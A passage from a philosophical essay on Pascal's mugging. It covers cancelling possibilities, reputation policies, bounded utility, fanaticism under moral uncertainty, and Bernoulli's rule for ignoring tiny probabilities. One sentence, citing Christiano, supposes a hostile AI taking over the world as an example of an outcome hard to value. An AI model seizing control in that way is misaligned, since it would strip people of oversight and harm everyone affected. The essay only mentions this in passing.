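People sometimes dismiss all work on preventing extinction as a mugging of this kind. A common reply is that many of the probabilities aren't tiny. The blog post *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* argues that even if we should ignore extremely low probabilities, we shouldn't ignore a risk of 1 or 10 percent, or else Russian roulette would be fine with enough chambers in the gun. It adds that a mugger's stakes are hypothetical, whereas we know, for example, that about 10¹⁸ insects exist and might be able to suffer. This second difference doesn't always hold, because Balfour's mugger takes his stakes from published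 research and only his probabilities are far-fetched.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

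Price accepts that his principle could prohibit almost anything if someone claimed a big enough disaster. He says that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for a disaster caused by AI are far from tiny. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, is unsure how much to worry, but he wants many people to think seriously about the risk because lowering it by 0.1 percent would save over eight million lives in expectation.

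A large overall risk doesn't mean that one person's contribution is likely to matter. But if several projects all protect the same ten quadrillion future people, the size of that future doesn't help to choose between them, and the best project is the one with the highest chance of success per pound. Suppose £2 billion spent on preventing pandemics would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Each £2 would then have, on average, a one in a trillion chance of saving humanity, which is a thousand times the chance from the pint. Balfour's mugger can win only if Pascal doesn't think of another use for the money, or if the mugger can promise a larger future than anyone else.

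### When to look further

After Balfour's Pascal buys the pint, the mugger warns him that every action carries some risk of ending humanity, so from now on he must work out which one carries the least. If he drives to one grocery shop, he might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop's bright orange packaging might make some future leader rash.

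Pascal suggests treating the two risks as equal, much as Ord and colleagues do when someone objects that their formula would forbid dropping a pencil. The mugger answers that the risks are unlikely to be exactly equal, and that Pascal needs "constant vigilance" to find the difference. No investigation Pascal could carry out would reveal it. But someone who simply multiplies probabilities by stakes has to keep looking, because even a one in a quadrillion chance that another minute's thought would save humanity is worth ten lives.

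Inquiries that worked, such as the collider safety reviews, help show when an inquiry is reasonable. The reviewers had more evidence than a stranger's word, since physicists had described how strangelets and black holes might behave. They could check the danger against evidence from the Moon, the stars and the rate of supernovae, and a bad result could have stopped the experiments. The reviews also cost little compared with the colliders. Kent wanted them to go further, and argued in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that someone should be assigned to look for flaws in the case for safety.

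The man in the pub offers no evidence beyond his story, but Pascal could phone the brewery and ask whether it makes vaccines. The call would take a few minutes and could change his mind. Bostrom's mugger could provide evidence himself by filling Pascal's empty hand with gold, which should be easy for someone who can grant 10¹⁸ happy days. If he refuses, that is some evidence that he can't. If he says that his powers work only when nobody tests them, no check could change Pascal's decision, so there is no point in checking.

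The time spent checking a claim should be proportional to the evidence found so far, not to the reward offered. Pascal might give any stranger a minute, but give a second hour only to one whose story survived the first. The mugger then gains nothing by promising a larger reward. But Pascal can't justify this rule by maximizing expected utility without limiting how much a reward can count, because he would then still have to spend seven weeks on the man in the alley. To justify stopping after a minute, he has to set such a limit, ignore probabilities as small as 10⁻¹⁶, or find a reason to think they are even smaller.

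## Do opposite possibilities cancel the mugger's offer?

Pascal may find a reason to refuse the mugger by asking what would happen if he kept his wallet. In Bostrom's dialogue, he multiplies the reward by his chance of getting it if he pays, and assumes he has no chance of getting it otherwise.

### Only the difference counts

Let *p* be the probability that Pascal gets a reward of M if he pays, *q* the probability that he gets it if he refuses, and D the price. Paying has the higher expected utility when

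(*p* − *q*) × M > D

With Bostrom's numbers, *p* is 10⁻¹⁶, M is 10¹⁸ happy days and D is 1. If *q* is zero, the left side is 100 and Pascal should pay. If *q* is half of *p*, it is 50 and he should still pay. But if *q* equals *p*, the left side is zero and he should keep his wallet. So to justify paying, Pascal must think the reward is more likely if he pays than if he refuses, not just that the mugger might be honest.

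Opposite possibilities can also cancel a threat. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Pascal’s Mugging* points out that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause almost endless suffering outside our simulation, if whoever runs it has programmed it strangely. Nobody avoids typing those letters, because doing so might just as easily prevent the suffering.

Ordinary threats are different because the opposite possibilities are far from equally likely. A comment in the forum thread *Does this solve Pascal’s Muggings?* gives the example of an armed robber who wants your wallet. He might secretly intend to shoot only the people who pay, but from what we know about robbers, paying makes you safer, so it makes sense to hand over the wallet.

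### Many gods and many muggers

The many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager relies on a similar comparison. If one god might give believers infinite happiness, another, whom Yudkowsky calls "Professor God", might give it only to atheists. Any nonzero chance that Professor God exists gives disbelief the same infinite expected utility as belief.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, make the same kind of reply to the mugger. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal is reaching for his wallet when a stranger suggests that if he refuses, one of the mugger's colleagues might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused. The mugger calls this outlandish, but his own offer depends on taking outlandish possibilities seriously. Pascal decides that the colleague's gift is no less likely than the mugger's, and he keeps his wallet. Readers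 of Demski's essay on Lizard World suggested something similar about worlds that reward opposite policies.

Hiller and Hasan call a possibility salient once you have taken it into account in your decision. The mugger makes a remote reward for paying salient, while equally remote rewards for refusing go unnoticed. Hiller and Hasan allow you to discount the salient possibility if you can match it with one of the same probability and value that could follow from the opposite choice. The two can be different events. For example, if Pascal hands over his wallet, it might grow wings and fly into the mugger's sink, and if he keeps it, it might fly into his own.

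Opposite possibilities don't cancel just because each is improbable. Driving a car has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the driver should count the difference. The mugger also points out that he might knock Pascal out during any quadrillionth of a second, and that each of these possibilities is minute. But moving away makes all of them less likely, and no opposite possibility offsets that benefit, so Pascal steps back.

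Hiller and Hasan conclude that classical decision theory can handle the mugging without modification. Pascal adds outcomes that he had left out of the calculation and finds that they cancel. He doesn't limit his utility or round any probability down to zero.

They also argue that the mugging is a deeper problem than the St. Petersburg game. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed that game by saying that anyone who offers it is a liar, because nobody has an unlimited bank. The mugger doesn't need to show Pascal a bank, since he asks Pascal to accept only that there is some chance he will deliver. The game also needs someone to set it up, whereas you can imagine at any moment that the next person you meet is secretly the mugger. The point about the bank seems weaker to the extent that the game's prizes are in utility. Hájek and Smithson's argument implies that any chance that the person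 offering the game is honest makes its expected utility infinite, so calling them a probable liar doesn't solve that problem either.

The matching is also less straightforward when each side has infinitely many possibilities. Suppose each possibility contributes 1 unit of expected utility. If you match the first reward for paying with the first reward for refusing, the second with the second, and so on, everything cancels. But you could match the second reward for paying with the first for refusing, the third with the second, and so on. Every reward for refusing then has a partner, and one reward for paying is left over. You could leave a thousand over in the same way. Expected utility theory has no rule for choosing between these matchings, so this defence needs an extra principle, such as matching each possibility with its mirror image.

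### How exact must the balance be?

The many-gods reply doesn't require the opposite possibilities to be equally likely when the rewards are infinite. But Yudkowsky didn't think it would stop his mugger, because with finite rewards, any difference between the probabilities is multiplied by the stakes.

If the mugger offers 10¹⁸ happy days, Pascal can refuse as long as *p* exceeds *q* by no more than 10⁻¹⁸, which is 1 percent of *p*. At 10³⁰ days, the excess can be no more than one part in 100 trillion of *p*. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, any difference you could write out as a decimal would be too large.

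A Solomonoff prior probably won't balance the two possibilities so closely. Suppose the shortest program for a world where an Operator rewards people for refusing is one bit longer than the program for a world where he rewards them for paying. The longer program gets half the weight, so *p* − *q* is half of *p*, and the mugger has to double his offer to compensate. Pascal's decision could also depend on the choice of programming language. In another language, the program for rewarding refusal might be the shorter one, and he would then have an enormous expected reward for keeping his wallet.

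Hiller and Hasan allow that some of the possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but they think Pascal has no reason to give either side a higher total. This works if his uncertainty is evenly balanced. If he thinks *p* − *q* is as likely to be 10⁻¹⁷ as −10⁻¹⁷, the average is zero, and multiplying it by any reward still gives zero. But if he can say only that the difference lies somewhere in that range, the offer of 10¹⁸ days is worth anywhere from −10 to 10 units, and he can't use the calculation to decide what to do.

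Any reason to think that paying is slightly more likely to bring the reward would also upset an even balance, and the mugger's promise is such a reason.

### Do the mugger's words break the tie?

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argues that the mugger's words must be some evidence of what he will do, because people do what they say more often than chance would predict. Another replies that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person. If he is lying about that, he began with an outrageous lie for profit, and there is no reason to trust the rest of what he says.

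Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger's offer is evidence against his having magic powers. By Bayes' rule, Pascal should compare how likely people with and without such powers would be to try to get his wallet. Anyone who could create quadrillions of happy days would hardly need 10 livres. If such a being is a thousand times less likely than an ordinary person to try this, the offer should lower Pascal's credence in the mugger's powers from 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻¹⁸.

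This makes the mugger less credible, but it doesn't show that *p* and *q* are equal. Suppose he does have the powers, odd as it is that he wants the wallet. He might be testing how gullible people are and plan to reward only those who refuse, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if that were exactly as likely as his rewarding Pascal for paying, as he said he would. Suppose Pascal assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁹ to a reward for paying and 9 × 10⁻²⁰ to a reward for refusing. The difference is 10⁻²⁰, so any offer above 10²⁰ days is enough to make him pay. Possibilities that have nothing to do with the mugger may still cancel, but they don't remove this difference.

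Pascal could decide instead that Operators usually do the opposite of what they say. He would then be safe from this mugger, but a thief who knew about his theory could promise him a vast reward for *keeping* his wallet, and Pascal would hand it over.

### Larger promises and cheaper lies

Even if the tie breaks in the mugger's favour, the difference might shrink as he promises more. *Counting On Numbers* (Baumann 2009), a reply to Bostrom, begins with a game in which two people each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first. In another version, you name a number *n*, I name a number *m*, and I win if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1. This is the same game, because I still win by naming the higher number. Pascal plays it when he names a probability of one in 10 quadrillion before he hears the offer.

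According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Baumann considers it "extremely implausible" that the probability of the mugger keeping his promise would be independent of what he promises. Pascal is more likely to receive 10 units than 1,000, so he should hear the offer before setting a probability, and set a lower one for a larger offer. Gwern adds that a probability for any promise at all would have to cover promises whose truth no procedure can determine. The mugger can avoid that difficulty by promising only happy days.

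The post *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount. If Pascal doubts that the magic exists, a larger promise gives him no further reason for doubt. A commenter replies that the right probability depends on what the mugger promises. Even if you think there is only a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that he can and will keep any promise he makes, you would probably give him about an 80 percent chance of success if he promised to do an easy card trick. The author answers that the chance of the mugger doing the trick by real magic is still tiny.

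A small promise is easier to believe because the mugger could keep it in several ways. He might have 20 livres at home, or be good at cards. As the promise grows, fewer of these ordinary means would be enough to keep it, and Pascal's credence should fall sharply. By the time the mugger offers 10¹⁸ happy days, only magic could deliver them. Adding another zero rules out no other means, so Baumann's reply needs some further reason for the probability to keep falling.

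One such reason is that a liar never has to deliver, so he can name whichever number works best. A real Operator would have to supply whatever he promised, and could get a wallet by offering just two happy days. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* recommends that we don't reward people for saying larger numbers. We can care much more about saving 20,000 birds than 2,000 if we can check the figures, but we should not if someone designing a pamphlet made them up.

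An enormous promise is therefore evidence of lying, but probably not strong enough to cancel the offer. A promise of 3^^^^3 lives would be cancelled only if honest Operators were about 3^^^^3 times less likely than liars to name that number, which seems unlikely because the number takes only a few symbols to write. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post notes that even if you put the chance that a threat to 3^^^3 people is real at 1 divided by the square root of 3^^^3, the expected number of deaths would still be the square root of 3^^^3. The leverage penalty makes the probability fall faster, but it is based on how many people you could affect, not on how people lie.

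Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries to choose a rate in advance. He says that the probability of the mugger delivering *x* happy days is

1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the chance of the mugger promising *x* days is 1 in 2ˣ, which makes the whole offer worth about two billionths of a day. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who says that if he was going to offer *x* days, another 2ˣ colleagues are silently offering the same. This cancels the 1 in 2ˣ. Every possible value of *x* now contributes up to a millionth of a day, the contributions approach that figure as *x* grows, and their sum is infinite. Pascal considers them almost certainly liars, but dividing an infinite sum by 1,000 quadrillion leaves it infinite.

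Pascal can restore a finite answer by choosing a probability that falls exponentially. But he admits that he chooses it only to keep his wallet, and the Boss may have still more colleagues. He could refuse to assign probabilities here, but then he would need to explain why he assigns them to anything else. These problems lead Hiller and Hasan to look for a solution in the rewards for refusing.

### The cost of a reputation

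So far Pascal has considered only a single encounter, but if he pays, other muggers may hear about it. One of Yudkowsky's commenters argues that anyone could control him with a few unfounded claims and big enough numbers, and that "once word gets around" he would have no acceptable outcomes left. He should therefore compare a policy of paying with a policy of refusing.

Suppose Pascal has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of ever meeting a real Operator, who would give him 10¹⁸ happy days, and that meeting more impostors doesn't change this chance. A policy of paying every mugger then has an expected reward of 100 happy days. If each wallet is worth one happy day and his reputation attracts more than 100 muggers, he will lose more than he expects to gain, so he should adopt a policy of refusing. In Russell's dialogue, the gang delights Pascal because he expects a surplus from every mugging, but muggers who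 come only because he pays don't make him any more likely to meet an Operator.

This gives Pascal a good reason to refuse modest offers but not larger ones, because the policy's expected reward grows with the size of the promise, while its cost depends on the number of muggers who approach him. If the promise were 10³⁰ days, the expected reward would justify paying 100 trillion muggers.

A policy of refusing may work better against threats. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that Yudkowsky's version disappears if you commit in advance to ignoring all blackmail. Someone who threatens people for money has no reason to threaten you if he knows you won't pay, so refusing could mean fewer threats and fewer deaths. But he might threaten everyone regardless and kill 3^^^^3 people whenever someone refuses. Paying still leads to fewer expected deaths unless that is less likely than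 refusal preventing an equally large threat. The post also says the commitment doesn't help with Bostrom's mugger, who offers a trade that would benefit both sides if he were honest.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, notes that the mugging requires another agent who interacts with you strategically. He thinks someone who maximizes expected value might therefore avoid it by following a decision rule that takes better account of such interactions, but he calls this speculation and has no concrete proposal. A rule that only kept your probabilities secret wouldn't be enough, since a mugger who didn't know them could still name 3^^^^3 from the start.

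Even a successful rule of this kind would not affect other long shots. In *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, Kaczmarek imagines a warlord who withholds medicine from millions of children. She promises to release it in exchange for your pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. If five million children need the medicine and the chance of snow is one in a million, handing over your change would save five lives in expectation. Kaczmarek acknowledges that she could be lying, but she can't make snow more likely by talking about it, and you have no reason to think that refusing gives the children an equal chance of getting the medicine.

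Hiller and Hasan similarly say that their argument answers Balfour's mugger only where the risks to future people are symmetrical. That may be true of choosing between two grocery shops, but it is much less plausible for vaccine research, which is more likely to prevent a plague than to cause one. A donor considering such research may face a small difference in the probability of success and a very large number of lives, even without a mugger. If the donor's utility function puts no limit on the value of saving more lives, those stakes can still outweigh any sure good the money could do elsewhere.

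## Would a limit on utility stop the mugger?

Enormous stakes would sway Pascal or the donor less if there were a limit to how much any outcome could matter to them. A utility function is bounded if there is some number B such that every outcome has a utility between −B and B. More happy years can still always be better than fewer, but the extra years must eventually add less and less utility, because the total can never exceed B.

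Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, uses the function 100 × tanh(*x*/100) as an example. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, levels off at 1, so this function levels off at 100 without ever reaching it. Suppose *x* is the number of happy years Pascal gains. At first, value rises almost in proportion to years, with 1 year worth 1 unit and 10 years worth 9.97. Additional years then add less and less, so that 100 years are worth 76.2 units, 200 are worth 96.4 and 500 are worth 99.99. Years of suffering have the same values but negative, levelling off at −100.

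If Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise is *p*, the promise is worth at most *p*B to him, whatever number the mugger names. With a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and a bound of 100, that is 10⁻¹⁴ units, or about a third of a microsecond of happiness. The wallet is worth a happy day, which is 0.0027 units, so Pascal keeps it. To change his decision, the mugger would have to provide enough evidence to raise Pascal's credence to about 1 in 36,500. A threat can count for more than a promise, because it could take Pascal from near the top of the scale to near the bottom, but it can count for at most 2*p*B.

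### Reasons to accept a limit

A bound on utility guarantees that expected utilities converge, whereas de Blanc proved that they fail to converge for many unbounded utility functions. Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the usual axioms of expected utility theory also imply a bound if they apply to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.

The continuity axiom rules out unbounded utility. Suppose you prefer a ticket for the St. Petersburg game to a happy day, and a happy day to nothing. Continuity requires you to prefer the happy day to a small enough chance of the ticket, with nothing otherwise. But if the game's prizes have unbounded utility, even a one-in-a-googolplex chance of the ticket has infinite expected utility, so you would prefer any chance of it to the happy day, which violates the axiom. With bounded utility, the game has a finite value,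 so a small enough chance of playing it is worth less than the happy day.

This argument depends on including the infinite gamble. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, the best-known derivation of expected utility from axioms, covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, where unbounded utility causes no contradiction. Savage's axioms do imply a bound, but *Utility need not be bounded* proposes revised axioms that don't. These admit the St. Petersburg game as a kind of second-class option and exclude games whose infinite sums have no definite value. The axioms therefore give you a reason to accept a bound only if you think they should hold for every gamble you can describe.

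Russell and Isaacs argue that the axioms should be obeyed in infinite cases too, because the reasons for obeying them in finite cases apply equally. Lin, who would pay $50 not to learn what her St. Petersburg ticket had won, can also lose money by trying to swap it. Someone across town offers her another such ticket plus $100 in exchange for hers, so she pays $50 for a ride there. On the doorstep she learns that the other ticket has won $16. She still values her own above any finite sum, so she goes home without swapping. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won, so she has lost $50 for nothing. Someone with bounded utility would never be caught this way.

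Russell and Isaacs don't think this argument strictly requires a bound. Their character Maggie considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, so she always takes the option with the higher chance of the aquarium and uses the park only to break ties. Her preferences avoid Lin's problem, although ordinary numbers can't represent them. In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Russell (2020) proves that preferences that avoid the problem can in general be represented by lists of bounded numbers, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary. Such preferences wouldn't help Pascal much, because Maggie would give up any number of trips to the park for a 10⁻¹⁶ increase in her chance of seeing the aquarium, so a mugger who offered her the aquarium would succeed. She would also need continuity to stop him.

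### A gamble that is better than itself

Christiano's *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* uses only preferences between gambles to show that the problem doesn't come from the expected utility formula. Suppose there is an endless list of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before, so that you would always trade a prize for a coin flip between nothing and the next prize. Now consider a gamble that gives you nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on.

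We can replace each possible result with a coin flip between nothing and the next prize. Nothing becomes a coin flip between nothing and the first prize, the first prize becomes a coin flip between nothing and the second, and so on. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble should be better than the old one. But its chance of nothing is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, its chance of the first prize is 1/4, and its chance of the second is 1/8. These are the same chances as in the old gamble, so you would have to prefer the gamble to itself.

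If outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad, the contradiction is worse. Suppose a gamble wins you 1 unit of utility with probability 1/2, loses you 3 with probability 1/4, wins you 9 with probability 1/8, loses you 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. These outcomes contribute +0.5, −0.75, +1.125, −1.6875 and so on to the expected utility. If you group each win with the loss after it, every pair is negative, so the gamble looks worse than nothing. But if you set aside the first win and group each loss with the win after it, every pair is positive, and the same gamble looks better than nothing.

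Someone could deny that improving every part of a gamble must improve the whole. Christiano finds this hard to accept, and thinks that a person committed to unbounded utility would do better to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities. Commenters on his post suggest the milder response of keeping unbounded utility but insisting that extremely good outcomes are always unlikely enough for expected utilities to converge, which is in effect a leverage penalty. Christiano replies that, given his actual uncertainty, the expected number of happy people already seems to diverge, as the expected payoff of the St. Petersburg game does.

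He also has a practical complaint about unbounded utility. When he tried to estimate how valuable it would be to speed up technological progress, or how bad it would be for a hostile AI to take over the world, he could find no sensible way to get coherent answers if utility rose in proportion to population. He thinks that with a large but finite bound, even someone who took 3^^^3 units of utility seriously would probably do best to stay sane, keep their options open and work out what is going on.

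None of this shows that anyone's utility is bounded. Yudkowsky wrote, in reply to an earlier argument of this kind, that "the utility function is not up for grabs." He loves life without any upper limit, and he doesn't think he should stop just to make a theorem more convenient. One of Christiano's commenters answers that people can easily say they have unbounded utility without this affecting how they make decisions. People don't act as if every choice had an infinite or undefined value, so the claim may describe a feeling about long lives rather than a rule that anyone follows.

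### The trades a bounded agent refuses

A bound also makes Pascal turn down offers that seem excellent. Suppose he is certain to get 300 happy years, which are worth 99.5 units on Baker's curve. An honest angel offers him a 99 percent chance of three million years instead. That chance is worth at most 0.99 × 100 = 99 units, so he refuses, and he would still refuse if the angel offered 3^^^^3 years.

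The corresponding result for losses is harder to defend. Pascal would prefer a 99 percent chance of three million years of torture to the certainty of 300 years, because the certain torture is worth −99.5 units and the gamble is worth at least −99.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this sort of refusal timidity. One might defend it on the grounds that a small extra risk matters a great deal when there is already so much to lose. They answer with a case in which the original prize is unlikely. A machine has a 10 percent chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. You can modify it to save 10,000, but then 1 percent of the time that it is switched on, it will malfunction and save only 999. This looks like a clear improvement, and so does a second modification that raises 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers 999 to 998.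 After a thousand such steps, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody.

If 1,000 lives are worth more than 99 percent of the bound, a bounded agent prefers the original machine. It must therefore reject at least one of the steps, even though each step multiplies the lives saved by ten in the likely case and loses one life in a case that is 99 times less likely.

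Small benefits and harms can also outweigh enormous ones. In one of Kosonen's examples, a coin toss creates a vast number of happy lives if it lands heads and gives one person a headache if it lands tails. You could enormously increase the number of lives, but tails would then give two people headaches. Near the upper bound on utility, the additional lives may add less value than the second headache removes. Similarly, near the lower bound, a chance of giving one more person a lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of creating a vast number of additional miserable lives.

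### How much good exists elsewhere

When the outcomes are other people's lives, the value of saving them depends on how close the whole world is to the bound, which may be influenced by places nobody can affect. Suppose you value a world by Baker's curve, where *x* is now the number of good lives it ever contains, in billions. If there are 10 billion such lives, saving another billion adds 0.99 units. If distant galaxies contain a further 500 billion, saving the same billion people adds only 0.00015 units, about 6,700 times less, even though nothing about those people has changed.

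This can reverse a decision. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the distant lives exist. You can set up a rescue that will save a billion people if they do, or one that will save two million people if they don't. The first has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.00015 = 0.00013 units and the second 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002, so you choose the second, even though the first would save 500 times as many people and is nine times as likely to work. Kosonen gives a similar case in which the choice depends on whether humanity's past was great or mediocre.

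Kosonen also shows that a bound on total well-being can lead you to choose what is worse for the people affected. Suppose you can either give each of 1,000 people one happy year, or toss a coin and give each of them three years if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The coin gives each person an expected 1.5 years, so they all prefer it if they care only about their expected number of years. But if you apply the first curve to the total, 1,000 years are worth almost exactly 100 units and an even chance of 3,000 years is worth 50, so you choose the certain year.

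These examples suggest why someone might accept a bound for their own happy years but not for the number of lives they save. Someone who has already lived 999 years may be running out of things to do, but the thousandth person rescued from a flood has as much to lose as the first. Baker cites the philosopher Bradley Monton, who argues that you can always imagine more orphans, and that the well-being of each added orphan matters as much as that of the others. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical of a bound even for one person's happy years, and more so for years of suffering, since another bad year doesn't seem less bad after many others.

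You could agree that every life has equal value and still use a bounded utility function, if utility measures willingness to take risks as well as value. You would value the billionth life as much as any other but be cautious about gambling for it. This caution has to be extreme, since it makes you refuse any number of additional lives to avoid a tiny additional risk. It also has to become a preference for gambling when the outcomes are bad, as it did when Pascal chose the 99 percent chance of longer torture.

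### How low must the limit be?

A bound protects Pascal only if *p*B is less than the price. With a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and a price of one happy day, the bound must be below the value of about 27 trillion happy years, if happy years count equally until their total approaches the bound. That seems ample for one person, and it also covers eight billion people with 40 good years left each, who total 320 billion years. But the ten quadrillion future people in Balfour's dialogue would have about 26,000 times as many happy years as the bound allows if they each lived for 70 years. An altruist would therefore have to either set the bound low enough to refuse Bostrom's mugger and treat almost all of that future as adding nothing, or set it high enough to count the whole future and give him the wallet.

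Kosonen gives a version of the mugging that works even if Pascal's utility is bounded, as long as the bounds are far enough apart. Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every fifty years. If the coin lands tails, everyone on Earth spends the next fifty years in excruciating pain. If it ever lands heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, but the chance of any heads in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts because the offer raises expected utility.

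Pascal might also be unsure where his bound is. Suppose he is 99 percent confident that it is 100 and 1 percent confident that it is 10³⁰. If he averages the two utility functions, treating a unit as the same amount in both, the average has a bound of about 10²⁸. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of reaching it is worth about a trillion units, so he pays. The average is still bounded, and a lower credence in the high bound would protect him. But if he considers an endless list of higher and higher bounds, his credence in them has to fall fast enough to keep the average finite, which is the same condition his credence in the mugger's promises had to meet.

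### Fanaticism under moral uncertainty

The bound might be a moral claim rather than a fact about Pascal's tastes, in which case he could be wrong about it. Baker examines a popular rule for choosing when you are unsure which moral theory is true. For each theory, you rate how strong a reason it gives you to choose an option, which Baker calls the option's choiceworthiness. You then multiply each rating by your credence in that theory and add up the results.

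Suppose you have a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory that rates one option at 10 and another at 5, and a credence of 0.00001 in a fanatical theory that rates them at 5 and 1,000,000. The first option has an expected choiceworthiness of about 10 and the second has about 15, so by this measure you should choose the second, even though you are almost certain that the fanatical theory is false. The enormous stakes come from the theory itself, without any promise from a mugger. Bounding utility in the theory you favour doesn't help, because an unbounded theory can still outweigh it if you give the unbounded theory any credence at all. Total utilitarianism, for example, puts no limit on the value of adding happy lives, and few people can be certain that it is false.

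Some of the rival theories are especially hard to rule out. Multiplying all of a moral theory's ratings by a googol gives a new theory that recommends the same actions for the same reasons, so no example can count against the new theory without also counting against the original. Baker argues that we don't know that every such amplified theory is false.

You could instead put the bound outside the theories, by applying Baker's curve to their ratings before averaging them. The moderate theory's preferred option is then worth about 9.97 and the fanatical theory's about 5, so you follow the moderate one. But the curve also hides differences that seem important. Suppose one theory, with a credence of 0.49, rates an option at 100,000, while another, with a credence of 0.51, rates the alternative at 10,000. Each theory rates the other's choice at zero. The curve turns both large ratings into 100,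 so you choose the alternative by 51 to 49, even though ten times as much is at stake on the other side.

Baker's second objection is that you should also doubt whether to apply the curve. Suppose you give 1 percent credence to the unbounded rule, which omits the curve, and average the two rules' results, weighted by credence. If the fanatical theory's rating for its option rises from 1,000,000 to 100 million, that option is worth about 1,005 under the unbounded rule and still about 5 under the bounded rule. The average is 15, compared with about 10 for the moderate option, so you would again choose the fanatical theory's option. Beckstead and Thomas similarly conclude that if you use expected utility to handle uncertainty about what is valuable, any credence in fanaticism will make you behave like a fanatic.

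In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (2025), Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who accepts fanaticism, tries to show that it dominates even if you are unsure whether value is bounded. In the example, you think there is a 50 percent chance that value is bounded, and you compare three offers. The first gives you 50,000 units of value if value is bounded. The second gives you 10 billion units if value is unbounded, which seems better. The third gives you a one in a googol chance of infinite value if value is unbounded, which is better than the second on the unbounded view. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that the third must be better than the first.

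Michael O'Connor objects in the comments that this argument treats value as something anyone can count, like apples, and assumes that the bounded and unbounded views count it in the same units. The blogger replies that the argument needs only a few comparisons between particular outcomes. But the comparison between the first two offers still depends on how a good outcome on one view compares with a good outcome on the other. Someone who thinks there is no fact about how they compare can reject the argument at that step, but will then need another way to decide what to do when the two views disagree. Baker considers rescaling the theories statistically so that none can dominate, but rejects this because it would make the rule insensitive to how much is at stake.

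Averaging the bounded and unbounded rules also assumes that you should choose between them by expected value, which a supporter of the bound denies. Baker leaves open the possibility that no further rule governs doubts about decision theory itself. If there is no such rule and the bounded rule is correct, Pascal should follow it and keep his wallet, even if he isn't certain it is correct.

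## May tiny or outlandish possibilities be ignored?

Pascal could also keep his wallet without limiting how much happy days are worth to him. He could believe the mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of delivering, but ignore that possibility when deciding what to do because it is so improbable. Unlike someone with zero credence in the mugger's claim, he could still change his mind if evidence turned up.

### Bernoulli's rule

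The idea that tiny possibilities may be ignored is almost as old as the St. Petersburg game. In a letter of 1714, Nicolas Bernoulli says that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they could bring an enormous gain. The letter appears in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, which Richard Pulskamp translated in 2013.

He worked out an example in 1728 for the mathematician Gabriel Cramer. In their version of the game, the prizes are 1 coin, 2, 4 and so on. Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay 20 coins to play, because they would regard winning that much as impossible. The prizes above 20 coins start at 32, and the chance of winning any of them is 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32. Someone who refuses to pay 20 coins must therefore be treating a chance of 1/32 as zero. The 16-coin prize also has a chance of 1/32, so Bernoulli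 dropped it too and valued the game at

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + 1/16 × 8 = 2 coins

In 1732 he kept the 16-coin prize and got 2½.

Cramer had explained the refusal by saying that money can bring only so much pleasure, which amounts to a bounded utility function. Bernoulli replied that people refuse because they are almost sure to lose. But he admitted that he couldn't say exactly where a probability becomes negligible, since there is no more reason to count a chance of 1 in 100 as zero than a chance of 1 in 99. Cramer saw this as an advantage of his own solution, because he could ask himself how much wealth would satisfy him but had no way to find the point at which a probability counts as zero.

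Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) revived Bernoulli's rule under the name Nicolausian discounting. Monton argues that we should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the stakes, because maximizing expected utility can give people a high probability of ending up needlessly poor and close to death. Nicholas Smith (2014) defended a weaker view. As Kaczmarek notes, Smith holds only that a rational person *may* ignore tiny probabilities, so someone who pays the mugger need not be irrational.

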